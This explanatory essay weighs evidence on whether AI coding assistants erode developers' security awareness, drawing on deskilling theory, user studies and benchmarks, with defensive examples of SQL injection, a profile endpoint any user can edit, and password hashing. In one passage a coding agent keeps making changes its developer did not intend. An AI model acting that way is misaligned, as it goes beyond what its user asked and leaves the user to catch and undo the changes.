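# Whether AI coding assistants erode software developers' security awareness over time

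## What the deskilling claim says about developers and security

An AI coding assistant is a tool, built on a language model, that writes or changes code on request. The simplest kind finishes the line a programmer is typing. The most capable kind, the agent, carries out many-step tasks on its own and operates other software to do so, according to *Generative AI in Software Development* (2026), a report from eu-LISA, a European Union IT agency. A developer who has any of these tools write code is delegating that work.

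Some researchers think developers who delegate work to AI coding assistants lose skill without noticing. Deskilling is a loss of skill in a worker or an occupation because a machine does the work that built and maintained the skill. In software security, the worry is that people who no longer write code stop thinking about how an attacker might abuse it, and that over the years they lose the ability to do so or never gain it. This claim is about whole careers, but most of the direct evidence comes from single sessions, and no study has followed developers' security skill for that long.

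Developers are delegating more of their coding to AI. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which draws on the programming site's annual survey. In March 2025, Cursor, an AI code editor, had 2.5 times as many people using line completion as agents; by April 2026, twice as many used agents as line completion (InfoQ, 2026). The fullest estimate of how much code AI writes comes from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they said that agents wrote about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. (The shares add up to more than 100% because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of answer bands.) Robbes, Matricon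 and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for traces of agents instead of surveying developers. They found them in at least 72% of recently started open-source projects, compared with 26% of older ones, though many of the new projects are themselves AI tools. Google's own figure for April was 75% of new code, subject to engineers' approval, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns that company figures and surveys measure different things.

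### A vulnerability in one line

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something its owner did not intend. SQL injection is one of the oldest kinds, and it fits in a single line. Many websites keep their accounts in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up a user by the name a visitor types into a form. In Python, a programmer might write:

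```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

This glues whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a command. If the visitor types `alice`, the database returns Alice's record. But a visitor could also type this:

```
' OR '1'='1
```

The opening quotation mark closes the name early, and the database takes the rest as part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
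```

Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the database hands back every user's record. The safe version is no longer than the unsafe one:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The program now sends the command and the name to the database separately. The question mark marks where the value goes, and the database treats anything supplied there as a value, including quotation marks. If an attacker enters SQL code as the name, the database only searches for a user with that text as their name.

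Both versions pass the test a programmer is most likely to run, which is to type `alice` and see whether Alice comes up. A tester who tried `O'Brien` would get an error from the unsafe line, because the apostrophe ends the name too soon. Unlike an ordinary bug, which tends to show up in use, a vulnerability usually goes unnoticed until someone considers what a hostile user might do or a hostile user finds it.

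*Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) includes code that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, generated to let people upload files to a website. The code works, but it also lets an uploader reach folders that should be off limits, overwrite other people's files and place a malicious program on the server. The example shows how a feature can work correctly and still be insecure. It is weak evidence of how often current assistants make such mistakes, because GPT-4o dates from 2024, and experiments disagree on whether developers with assistants produce less secure code.

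### Four parts of security awareness

The term "security awareness" covers four abilities: knowing how attackers break code, thinking of this without being prompted, spotting flaws, and judging correctly how secure one's own code is.

A developer working on the user search above has the *knowledge* if she can explain why the quotation mark matters. She has *unprompted attention* if she thinks of it when she is asked only to "add a search box" and nobody has mentioned security. *Detection* is noticing the unsafe line in the middle of a colleague's 400-line change. The usual measure of detection is the detection rate, the share of the vulnerabilities present that a reviewer or a tool finds before release. False alarms need counting as well, since a reviewer who flags every line will find every vulnerability. She has *calibrated confidence* if how sure she is matches how often she is right.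 If she is 90% sure that each of ten functions is safe, about nine of them should be.

Developers' security knowledge, attention, detection and confidence can change separately because they depend on different things. Knowledge depends largely on memory. Attention depends on the task and its stated requirements. Detection takes practice at reading code, and it suffers when there is too much code to read. Confidence needs feedback to be accurate, and feedback is scarce in security. A query vulnerable to injection may run for years before anyone attacks it, and seem sound until then.

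A developer who understands SQL injection may still accept an unsafe line of code because the search box works. Glas and colleagues warn that experienced developers risk overtrusting an assistant's output even when they know secure coding practice. Novices may not know there is anything to look for. Glas and colleagues also cite interviews in which developers were sure they could catch security flaws in AI output, though their actual performance fell short. Their briefing paper summarises other people's research, so it is more useful for describing the problem than for measuring it.

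An assistant could plausibly increase a developer's knowledge of security while reducing how often they think about it. A developer might learn about injection by asking the assistant to explain it, then let it write every query for a month without thinking about injection once. A quiz would show only the gain in knowledge. Similarly, a study showing that developers with assistants *feel* more secure is evidence about their confidence, but doesn't show whether they would spot a flaw.

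### Deskilling from Braverman to Bainbridge

The modern debate about deskilling goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A later retrospective, *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*, calls the book the foundational text of labour process theory, the study of how employers organise and control work. Braverman argued that employers separate the conception of work from its execution. Managers and engineers take over the planning, and workers keep simplified steps that need less training and give them less control. He saw this happening in offices as well as factories. Many readers have since reduced the book to a law that capitalism makes jobs ever simpler. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman himself considered this claim too simple.

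Braverman's account fits programming only in part. He described factory workers who no longer planned their work but still carried it out, whereas developers who delegate to an assistant keep much of the planning and give up the execution. Management is also less clearly responsible, since many developers adopted assistants willingly, though perhaps not under conditions they chose. Salivio (2026), in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, reports a European survey in which 67% of respondents had noticed more pressure to be productive because of AI tools. Braverman was also writing mainly about jobs, and a job can come to require less skill without the person who holds it losing any.

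*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the better guide to what happens to the person. Bainbridge considered industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls handle normal operation and a human operator stands by for trouble. Her central point was that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to step in.

Operators lose manual skill first. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly in a few moves, but after a long period of watching the machine, they may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. Knowledge also fades, because people quickly recall only what they use often. Classroom teaching cannot simply replace practice, since this kind of knowledge develops through use and feedback on whether it worked. Yet operators have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more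 skill than routine operation.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also check less well when the equipment has run acceptably for a long time, a tendency now called automation complacency. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operators of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She concluded that the systems that fail least often may need the greatest investment in operator training.

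Much of this applies to code, but not all of it. An operator in a control room may have seconds or minutes to act, whereas a developer can reread a change the next day, run a scanner over it or ask a colleague. On the other hand, a plant in trouble usually sets off an alarm eventually, while a query vulnerable to injection does not. Bainbridge also based her argument on what psychologists knew about memory and attention, not on measurements of operators' skills over time. Her paper gives good reasons to expect deskilling among developers who delegate, but finding out whether it has happened requires data on the developers themselves.

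### Three hypotheses

The deskilling claim bundles together three hypotheses, which concern different people and different stretches of time.

The **attention hypothesis** is that, within a single task, asking an assistant for code removes an occasion to think about attackers. For example, a developer who writes the user search by hand has to decide how the name gets into the query, and may consider attackers while doing so. Evidence against the hypothesis would be that developers with an assistant brought up security as often as developers without one, either in a security instruction (an explicit request that the code be secure) or when checking the result. If they thought about security during review instead of while writing, and caught the same flaws, nothing would be lost. Developers were pasting in Stack Overflow snippets without fully understanding them long before assistants existed,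 as Glas and colleagues note, so a fair comparison would often be with something less careful than handwritten code.

The **formation hypothesis** is that people who learn to program with an assistant fail to acquire security skill in the first place. The evidence against it would be a group of newcomers who trained with AI and, once it is switched off, find and avoid vulnerabilities as well as a similar group who trained for just as long without it. Newcomers' own opinion of their progress is much weaker evidence. Glas and colleagues cite research in which many novices reported lasting improvements in their skills, but they also warn that getting working results from an assistant can give inexperienced users a misleading sense of competence.

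The **decay hypothesis** is that developers who already have the skill lose it through lack of practice. It would be seriously weakened if experienced developers, tested without AI before and after several years of heavy delegation, showed no decline, or declined no more than colleagues who kept writing code by hand. Many developers now delegate enough to be tested. In the JetBrains survey, one in five developers writes no code without AI help, and about a quarter of senior developers have agents generate more than 80% of theirs. The average respondent still writes about a quarter of their code unaided, which may be enough practice to maintain a skill, though nobody knows how much is needed.

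The deskilling claim depends in large part on whether reviewing code counts as security practice. In the survey that Salivio reports, 59% of respondents said they always verify what AI produces. These developers may be getting more security practice than they ever got from writing code if they work out what an attacker could do with each query. But if they only run the program and see that Alice's record comes up, they are getting almost none, much like Bainbridge's operators filling in their logs.

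The hypotheses can be true or false independently of one another. A developer might ignore injection all week while delegating code to an assistant, yet still spot the unsafe line at once when someone asks her to look for it. Her case would support the attention hypothesis but not the decay hypothesis. Claims about effects over years often extrapolate from a single session by assuming, plausibly, that a developer who pays less attention gets less practice and eventually loses skill.

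### Performance with the assistant and without it

A developer's performance on a task with AI available (assisted performance) can improve while her performance on the same task without AI (unassisted performance) declines, or vice versa.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60% of the vulnerabilities in the code she reads. Some years later she works with a tool that finds 80% by itself, and her own unassisted rate has dropped to 40%. If her misses and the tool's are unrelated, the share that slips past both is

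(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12

so together they catch 88%. She has lost a third of her skill, and the code she signs off is far safer than before. Had she kept her old ability, the share slipping through would have been 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A third of the flaws that now escape (4 of every 12) escape because of what she lost. An employer looking at the 88% would see nothing to worry about.

The assumption that the tool's misses and the reviewer's are unrelated is optimistic. A reviewer who trusts the tool may read less carefully, and the subtle flaws that the tool misses may be the same ones she misses. In either case, more than 12% would get through.

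The attention hypothesis concerns what developers do while the assistant is on. The formation and decay hypotheses concern what developers can do alone, so an experiment that leaves the assistant on for the final test cannot settle either one, because it measures the person and the tool together. Even an unassisted test can mislead if it uses only routine flaws. Bainbridge's operator takes over after the automatic system has failed. The equivalent for a developer is handling a vulnerability that the assistant wrote and the scanner missed, which is unlikely to be as obvious as a simple injection flaw in a search box.

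## How delegation moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it

The attention hypothesis starts with what a developer has to decide when writing code by hand. Suppose a website lets people edit their profiles. A developer writing that feature has to specify whose profile to change, so she has to decide where the user's identity comes from. She also has to do something with the text the user submits, and she either writes a check on who may make the change or leaves one out. She might think of an attacker at any of these steps, though none of them guarantees that the code is secure.

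Developers skip those moments when they prompt an assistant. "Let users update their display name and bio" describes the feature, but it doesn't specify how to identify the user, what input to accept or who can edit which profile. The assistant has to make those choices to produce working code. When the developer tests the code on her own account, her profile changes, so she has little reason to wonder how the server identified her. After that, security comes up only if someone reads the code with an attacker in mind or asks the assistant to check it.

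Assistants fill in some of these choices much better than others. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 programming tasks whose descriptions never mentioned security, then attacked the finished programs. The agents usually got the features working, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. Every task came from a known vulnerability, and the selection favoured hard ones, so these results don't show how much everyday code is insecure. Attempts were both working and secure 34.3% of the time when the danger was a memory error, which a careful programmer prevents with a check right beside the risky operation, but only 0.7% of the time when the danger was giving out private data. Careful coding isn't enough to prevent the second kind of flaw, because someone has to decide which data is private,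 and the task descriptions left that out.

Existing code can supply some of the missing decisions. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents reproduce the security of the surrounding code, good or bad, in the code they add, even without being told to. A new feature is therefore likely to be more secure in a well-protected project than in an empty folder.

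Part of the problem also comes from missing instructions rather than missing ability. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave a model security requirements that a program had selected from the text of each task. Across 28 server applications, the share of working ones that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. The stricter applications failed more functional tests, in one case by refusing the five-character password that a test used. The size of the gain is uncertain because the requirements came from Farinha's own manual and each condition had only one attempt per task. Still, the model could evidently write protections that it left out when nobody asked for them.

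### Fifteen developers and a coding agent

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, studied what developers do in this position. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them think aloud while working on a coding task (the other had no time for it). All 14 used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Each session, including the interview, took 45 to 60 minutes.

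Participants chose whichever of three tasks was closest to their normal work, and one person did all three. They could build the profile feature described above, set up a new server project, or fix a file upload function that sometimes put files in the wrong user's folder. The task descriptions contained no security requirements.

None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just spent about half an hour discussing it. Two caught a security flaw that the task hadn't pointed out. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were happy with code that still had vulnerabilities.

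The paper is inconsistent on the first of these figures. In the abstract and several later passages, all 14 left security out of their first prompts, but in one passage only 12 did. Since the lower figure appears only once, it is most likely a mix-up with the 12 who caught nothing.

Ignorance doesn't explain very well why participants left security out of their prompts. In the interviews, they named types of vulnerability and described how they guard against them. Most rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10. One said he treats the assistant as a slightly junior colleague whose work he has to check. Yet people who described the assistant this way didn't consistently ask it for secure code. Bappy and colleagues call this the prompting gap and attribute it to the design of the tools, which leads users to describe a function and wait for a suggestion. That is plausible, but they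 didn't test it, since all the participants used the same interface.

They describe the overall change as a shift from preventive to reactive security, in which developers think about attackers when they review code instead of when they write it. This fits what participants said about their work, but it fits the coding sessions less well, because most participants didn't visibly think about attackers during review either. Of the 14 participants, 12 didn't mention security in their first prompt and, as far as the observers could tell, didn't consider it later.

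### The profile that anyone could edit

Six participants attempted the profile task, which asked for an endpoint, an address on a server that accepts requests from other programs. The description specified that the user's browser or app would send data like this:

```json
{ "user_id": 123, "display_name": "Example Name", "bio": "Example Bio" }
```

A minimal solution in Python might look as follows:

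```python
@app.post("/update-profile")
def update_profile():
    data = request.get_json()
    db.execute(
        "UPDATE profiles SET display_name = ?, bio = ? WHERE user_id = ?",
        (data["display_name"], data["bio"], data["user_id"]),
    )
    return {"success": True}
```

The question marks protect this query against SQL injection, and the endpoint does what the description asks. But the server takes the ID of the profile to change from `data["user_id"]`, which the sender of the request can set to anything. User 123 can put 124 in that field and change another user's profile.

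The usual remedy is to take the identity from the session, a record that the server set up when the user logged in and that the user can't alter:

```python
user_id = session["user_id"]
```

The endpoint then ignores any number in the request, and a complete version also rejects requests from people who haven't logged in. If administrators need to edit other people's profiles, the code also needs to check who counts as an administrator. No assistant can work out that rule from the words "update their profile information".

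One participant, an engineer with about two years' experience, immediately pointed out that the assistant's code let any user update any profile. She knew what the code ought to do and compared it with what the assistant had written.

This design came partly from the task description, however, which put `user_id` in the request and required participants to handle it. The description allowed them to check that number against the logged-in user, but it didn't mention logging in. A developer working by hand from the same description could easily have written the same line. The example shows how an access rule can go unstated and unnoticed, which could also happen without delegation.

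Flaws like it are common in practice. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities in 200 publicly deployed applications written almost entirely by AI agents. The largest category was broken access control, meaning missing or incomplete checks on who may do what, which affected 64% of the applications. The researchers traced only nine vulnerabilities to an agent carrying out an unsafe instruction, but they could recognise such cases only when the instruction had survived in the project's files. They attributed far more (63.4%) to what they call knowledge defects, where the agent or the user may not have recognised that the application needed a protection.

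### What the developers thought had happened to them

Participants in Bappy's study disagreed about whether AI had made them less aware of security. One machine learning engineer said he had become lazy and that "security considerations take a backseat in my head", though he thought the productivity was worth it. Another developer said he used to think through edge cases more. A third said the assistant sometimes suggests something he hadn't thought of, and a fourth said he does the same things he always did. A fifth worried more about other people, who he felt were accepting code blindly while executives pushed the tools on them.

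These recollections are interesting because they are the only part of the study that goes back more than an hour, but they are poor measurements. A developer who has stopped noticing vulnerabilities is unlikely to realize it. Participants' descriptions of themselves also didn't closely match what they did. For example, one of the two who caught a flaw had said in his interview that he usually learns about problems when someone files a ticket.

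Bappy and colleagues had also expected the year a developer entered the profession to matter. They divided participants into a "pre-AI" group who started before 2022, an "AI-era" group who started in 2022 or 2023, and an "AI-native" group who started in 2024 or later. One of the two catches came from the pre-AI group and the other from the AI-era group, while the misses were spread across all three. The researchers concluded that a developer's group did not reliably predict security performance.

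With two catches, it could hardly have done so. Of the 14 people who coded, six were pre-AI, four AI-era and four AI-native. If cohort made no difference whatsoever, the chance that both catches would fall outside the AI-native group is

C(10, 2) / C(14, 2) = 45 / 91 ≈ 0.49

so the AI-native developers would come away with nothing about half the time by luck alone. A large real advantage for the older cohorts could produce the same result. The data can't tell these possibilities apart.

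The comparison between cohorts is also weak. Every AI-native participant had one year of experience, so the study can't separate any effect of learning with AI from the effect of inexperience. Two of the "pre-AI" developers had only two years' experience, so they would have started around the end of 2023, which doesn't fit the group's definition. Nobody in the study had more than five years' experience, so it leaves out developers who spent a decade writing code by hand before assistants arrived, the people one would most want to test for lost skill.

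### How far one session can carry the argument

The most serious gap in the study is that nobody did the tasks without AI, so it can't show whether delegation moved security thinking or whether these 14 developers already did little of it while writing code. They might have considered attackers while typing the endpoint by hand, or they might have typed `data["user_id"]` anyway. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam et al., 2026) included a condition without AI, and none of its 44 professional developers wrote a fully secure solution in either condition. Its tasks were different, but the result is a reason not to assume that unaided developers are reliably careful.

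Mousavi and colleagues do support the finding about prompts. They told participants in advance that the code would be judged on security as well as function, yet only seven of the 44 mentioned security when prompting GitHub Copilot. Five of those seven had copied the wording from the task description, and only two raised security deliberately. The copying suggests that a first prompt partly repeats the assignment. Bappy's assignments didn't mention security, so its absence from those 14 prompts may partly reflect how the researchers wrote the tasks.

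Bappy's study began with an interview about security, which should have put the subject in participants' minds and makes its absence from their prompts more striking. But little was at stake, and one participant said that although he was satisfied with his result, he wouldn't have been in his actual job. The sample is also too small to show that the true rate is near zero. Even if the 14 participants were a random draw from all developers, and 19% of developers would mention security, a sample this size would still contain no mentions about one time in twenty (0.81^14 ≈ 0.05). They were not in fact a random draw, since the researchers recruited through professional networks.

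Older records of everyday use show a similar pattern. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) sorted real ChatGPT conversations about code by what users wanted. Its automatic classifier labelled only 21 opening messages as requests for secure code, compared with thousands asking for new code or bug fixes. In 1,214 English conversations where a scanner had flagged a problem in ChatGPT's code, the classifier found six follow-up messages about security. The models are several generations old, and many of the users were probably not professionals. The classifier surely made mistakes too, but they are unlikely to hide a widespread habit of asking for security.

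There is decent evidence that developers rarely ask for security unprompted, and much weaker evidence that delegation is the cause. Bappy and colleagues also conclude that AI reorganises when developers use their security knowledge without eroding the knowledge itself, but one session can't show that. The interviews established that participants had some security knowledge at the time, but not how much they had a few years earlier or how much they would have by now if they had written more code by hand. The findings are equally compatible with stable knowledge that people fail to use and with knowledge that is slowly fading.

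### Asking the assistant what it missed

Several participants had found their own ways to manage the risk, without help from their tools or employers. One took away his agent's permission to write files after it kept making changes he hadn't intended. Another, alarmed that the agent could run scripts on his computer, prefers to approve every change individually. Restricting permissions protects the developer from the agent, but it doesn't protect the users of a website whose developer has accepted a vulnerable endpoint. Approving changes one at a time at least gives a person the chance to review each one.

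Other developers prepared instructions before giving the assistant a task. One used detailed prompt templates, and another wrote a configuration file at the start of the session. Bappy and colleagues describe such templates as security-oriented, but the contents they list are mostly application structure, testing frameworks, code style and error handling. A developer can write prompts with great discipline and still not specify who is allowed to edit what.

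The simplest and most promising habit was asking the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The second participant to catch a flaw did this after he had finished repairing the upload function. The assistant raised denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a server until it stops responding, and he admitted that he hadn't thought of them. A developer can do this without knowing about any particular flaw, as long as she remembers to ask and then acts on the answer.

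In a similar but more systematic test, Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 participants' saved chats and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practice. In the simpler task, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but only 42% of the cases where the program failed to check that it had reached the right server. In the harder task, which involved logging in through Google, it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the missing protections. Copilot was running GPT-4o at the time, so current assistants may well do better. But a newer model won't make developers follow its advice. One participant asked for a security review, received useful recommendations, and finished the task without following them.

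Bappy and colleagues call these strategies effective where developers applied them, which is a generous reading of a handful of observations. The strategies do show that some developers have noticed the gap and are trying to close it in review. Half of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said they struggle at that stage to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

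### Whether a security instruction closes the gap

The obvious remedy for prompts that omit security is to add security requirements. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested this on whole web applications. He wrote 100 specifications and had two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each build every application twice, once from a prompt that described only the application and once from the same prompt with a fixed paragraph of security requirements added. These requirements included parameterised queries like the one above, strong password hashing, secure cookies, and access control that confines users to their own data. The same automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

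The paragraph reduced the average number of reported findings from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14. After adjusting for the tool, language and complexity of each application, Andročec estimated a reduction of 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). The reduction was about the same for both agents. That is a good result for one paragraph of text, but roughly two thirds of the findings remained.

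The reported findings are scanner alerts, and Andročec did not confirm any of them as exploitable vulnerabilities. The count excludes 832 probable false alarms but includes informational notices. About half of the findings came from a passive scan, which inspects an application's responses without attacking it. Most of the improvement was in problems this kind of scan detects, such as missing security headers and loose cookie settings. These problems matter, but they are very different from the access-control flaw in the profile endpoint. A scanner without rules for who may edit which profile will have trouble detecting that the wrong person can. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the paragraph's demand for access control worked.

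High-severity findings in the applications' own code did fall, from 103 to 54. But the security paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications relied on, and high-severity warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. The rate per package didn't go up, so the increase came from the agents choosing more packages, not worse ones. Many were unnecessary. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications whose specifications involved no users or accounts. With the security paragraph, 36 of them included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it. The agents had treated the requirements partly as a list of features to build. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because the two sets of applications differ in what they contain as well as in how securely the agents wrote them.

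Wu and colleagues provide a useful check because they attacked running programs instead of counting alerts. They repeated their tasks with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, with a best result of 46.2%, and by about one point for the fourth. Scores for preventing leaks of private data stayed near the bottom even with the reminder. A general request for security evidently gets an assistant to use protections it can already write. The request doesn't specify which data is private or who owns each profile, so the developer still has to think of that and write it down.

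Most coding agents read a standing file of project instructions at the start of each session, so a team could put general security instructions there once instead of relying on developers to remember them. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from open-source projects. Of the files whose content they analysed, 14.8% contained security instructions and 75.9% contained testing procedures. Including security instructions more often would probably make the resulting code safer, but it would do much less for developers' own attention to security, because they would not have to think about instructions that the agent reads automatically.

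## Whether developers with an AI assistant produce less secure code

Researchers would need an experiment comparing developers with and without an assistant to find out whether Bappy's participants would have protected the profile endpoint better by hand. Several such experiments, on other tasks, have appeared since 2022. In the best-known early one, people with an assistant wrote less secure code, but most later experiments found little difference or a small benefit from the assistant.

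### Three early experiments

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 47 people and gave 33 of them an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The other 14 worked without AI, and both groups could search the web. They had up to two hours for short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting text, adding a row to a database, and opening files only from a permitted folder. On four of the five tasks the researchers analysed, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

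Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and only 15% were professionals. The comparison group had 14 people, so one person's mistake changes its error rate by seven percentage points. The result was statistically significant overall, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Two other experiments had different results, according to summaries in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). Sandoval and colleagues (2023) had 58 students program a shopping list in C, some of them with codex-cushman-001, a weaker OpenAI model. Students with the model produced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it. (*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes this as 10% more bugs, but the 10% was an upper limit.) Asare and colleagues (2024) gave 25 students and professionals two tasks in C,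 with or without GitHub Copilot. Copilot made no difference to security on the easier task, a user login. On the harder task, processing transactions, people with Copilot wrote more secure code.

The programming language may explain part of the disagreement. Sandoval and Asare used only C, and Perry and colleagues saw mixed effects on their C task. The experiments also used different models, tasks and participants, and results from samples this small can differ by chance. All three used models now several generations out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

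The result of any such experiment also depends on how well people do without AI. An assistant that makes a mistake a third of the time will look dangerous compared with careful programmers, but it will look helpful if the programmers are careless. To judge whether AI has made developers careless, it helps to know how they worked before they had it. Researchers have that information for one task, storing passwords.

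### How a website should store a password

A website can check its users' passwords without storing them. When someone registers, the site can put the password through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a fixed-length string and is impractical to reverse. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns `password` into 64 characters beginning `5e884898`. The site stores only this string, so a thief who copies the database doesn't get the passwords themselves. At the next login, the site hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored string.

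The thief can still guess. SHA-256 gives the same result for `password` on every website, so he can hash millions of common passwords once and look for matches across the whole database. A salt prevents this shortcut. It is a random value that the site generates for each user, mixes into the password before hashing, and stores next to the result. Two users with the same password now have different entries, so the thief has to attack each one separately, even if he can read the salts.

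SHA-256 is also fast, which lets an attacker try a huge number of guesses. Functions made for passwords are deliberately slow. For example, bcrypt repeats its work, typically 1,024 times or more, and most bcrypt libraries add a random salt automatically. Argon2 also uses a lot of memory, which makes it hard to run many guesses at once.

The password experiments score each solution from 0 to 7. It earns one point each for hashing, for salting, for a hash of at least 160 bits, for enough repetitions, for a function that needs a lot of memory, for a random salt, and for a salt of at least 32 bits. Some typical solutions would score as follows:

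| What the website does | Score |
|---|---|
| Stores the password as typed | 0 |
| Stores it in Base64, which turns `password` into `cGFzc3dvcmQ=` | 0 |
| Hashes it with MD5, an outdated function, and no salt | 1 |
| Hashes it with SHA-256 and no salt | 2 |
| Uses bcrypt with its usual settings | 6 |
| Uses Argon2 with a random salt | 7 |

Base64 scores zero because it only rewrites data in different characters, which anyone can convert back. The researchers treat a score of 6 as the industry standard. A developer who picks bcrypt reaches that score almost automatically, so a group's average mostly reflects how many people protected the passwords at all and how many of those chose bcrypt.

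### What developers did before they had assistants

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, asked 20 computer science students to build the registration page for a university social network. A follow-up the next year brought the total to 40. Half were told to store the passwords securely, and 12 of those 20 achieved at least some security. The other half got a description that didn't mention security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. Of the 28 students who failed, 15 said they would have done it properly for a real employer.

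To test that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up whose developer had just left. They hired 43 freelancers through Freelancer.com to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site. Again, only about half of the job descriptions asked for secure storage. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked the freelancer to store them securely.

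The freelancers did little better than the students. Of the 21 who had no security instruction, excluding one who suspected a study, four hashed the passwords in their first submission. Of the 21 who had the instruction, 13 did, a statistically significant difference, but five of those 13 used MD5 without a salt. In response to the follow-up request, one freelancer wrote "Sure, it's a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes, while another asked for an extra €20.

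Before assistants were common, most developers in these experiments didn't protect passwords unless someone asked them to. The same neglect in developers with assistants is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it.

### The same task with assistants available

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with 80 freelancers between February and June 2024. They randomly divided the freelancers into four groups of 20. One group got no special instructions, one was told to use an AI tool, one was told to store passwords securely, and one was told to do both. All four groups were free to use AI. As in 2019, anyone who submitted code that stored passwords in plain text was asked to fix it.

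The table compares the results with those from 2019. The 2019 paper doesn't give averages, but they can be calculated from the individual scores it lists. Two of the 2024 freelancers never got their code to work, so two groups have only 19 scores each.

| Instruction | Reported using AI | Hashed passwords at first | Average first score | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2019) | – | 4 of 21 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
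| Store securely (2019) | – | 13 of 21 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| None (2024) | 7 of 20 | 4 of 19 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI (2024) | 15 of 20 | 2 of 19 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store securely (2024) | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Use AI and store securely (2024) | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

(A sentence in the 2026 paper could be read as giving the 2019 first scores as 0.4 and 1.8. Those numbers are the gains since 2019.)

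Asking for security made by far the biggest difference. It raised the average first score from 1.3 to 4.0 in the groups with no AI instruction and from 0.3 to 3.3 in the groups with one. All four comparisons between groups with and without the security instruction were statistically significant.

Yardim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between participants who were told to use AI, who scored 0.3 on average, and those who weren't, who scored 1.3. These averages depend on the six people who hashed the passwords, four in one group and two in the other. If the instruction had no effect, chance alone would split those six at least that unevenly about two times in three.

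Among developers given no instructions, almost the same share hashed the passwords in 2024 (4 of 19) as in 2019 (4 of 21). The average rose only because all four who hashed them in 2024 used bcrypt, while two of the four in 2019 used weaker methods. Only one of the four in 2024 reported using AI.

### How much of the improvement came from AI

Final scores improved much more. In the groups with no instruction, the average after any request for a fix rose from 2.2 in 2019 to 5.2 in 2024. Yardim and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that AI assistance contributed to better security. It may have, but their data suggest that something else also raised scores. In 2019, the 14 uninstructed developers who were asked to fix their passwords averaged 2.0 afterward. In 2024, among those who were asked, the ten who reported using no AI averaged 4.6 and the five who had used it averaged 5.8.

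Something other than AI must therefore have changed, unless many developers used AI without admitting it. For example, tutorials may have switched from MD5 to bcrypt. The developers may also have differed, since the 2019 study recruited them on Freelancer.com and the 2024 study on Upwork, but their average experience with Java was similar, at 6.4 and 6.7 years.

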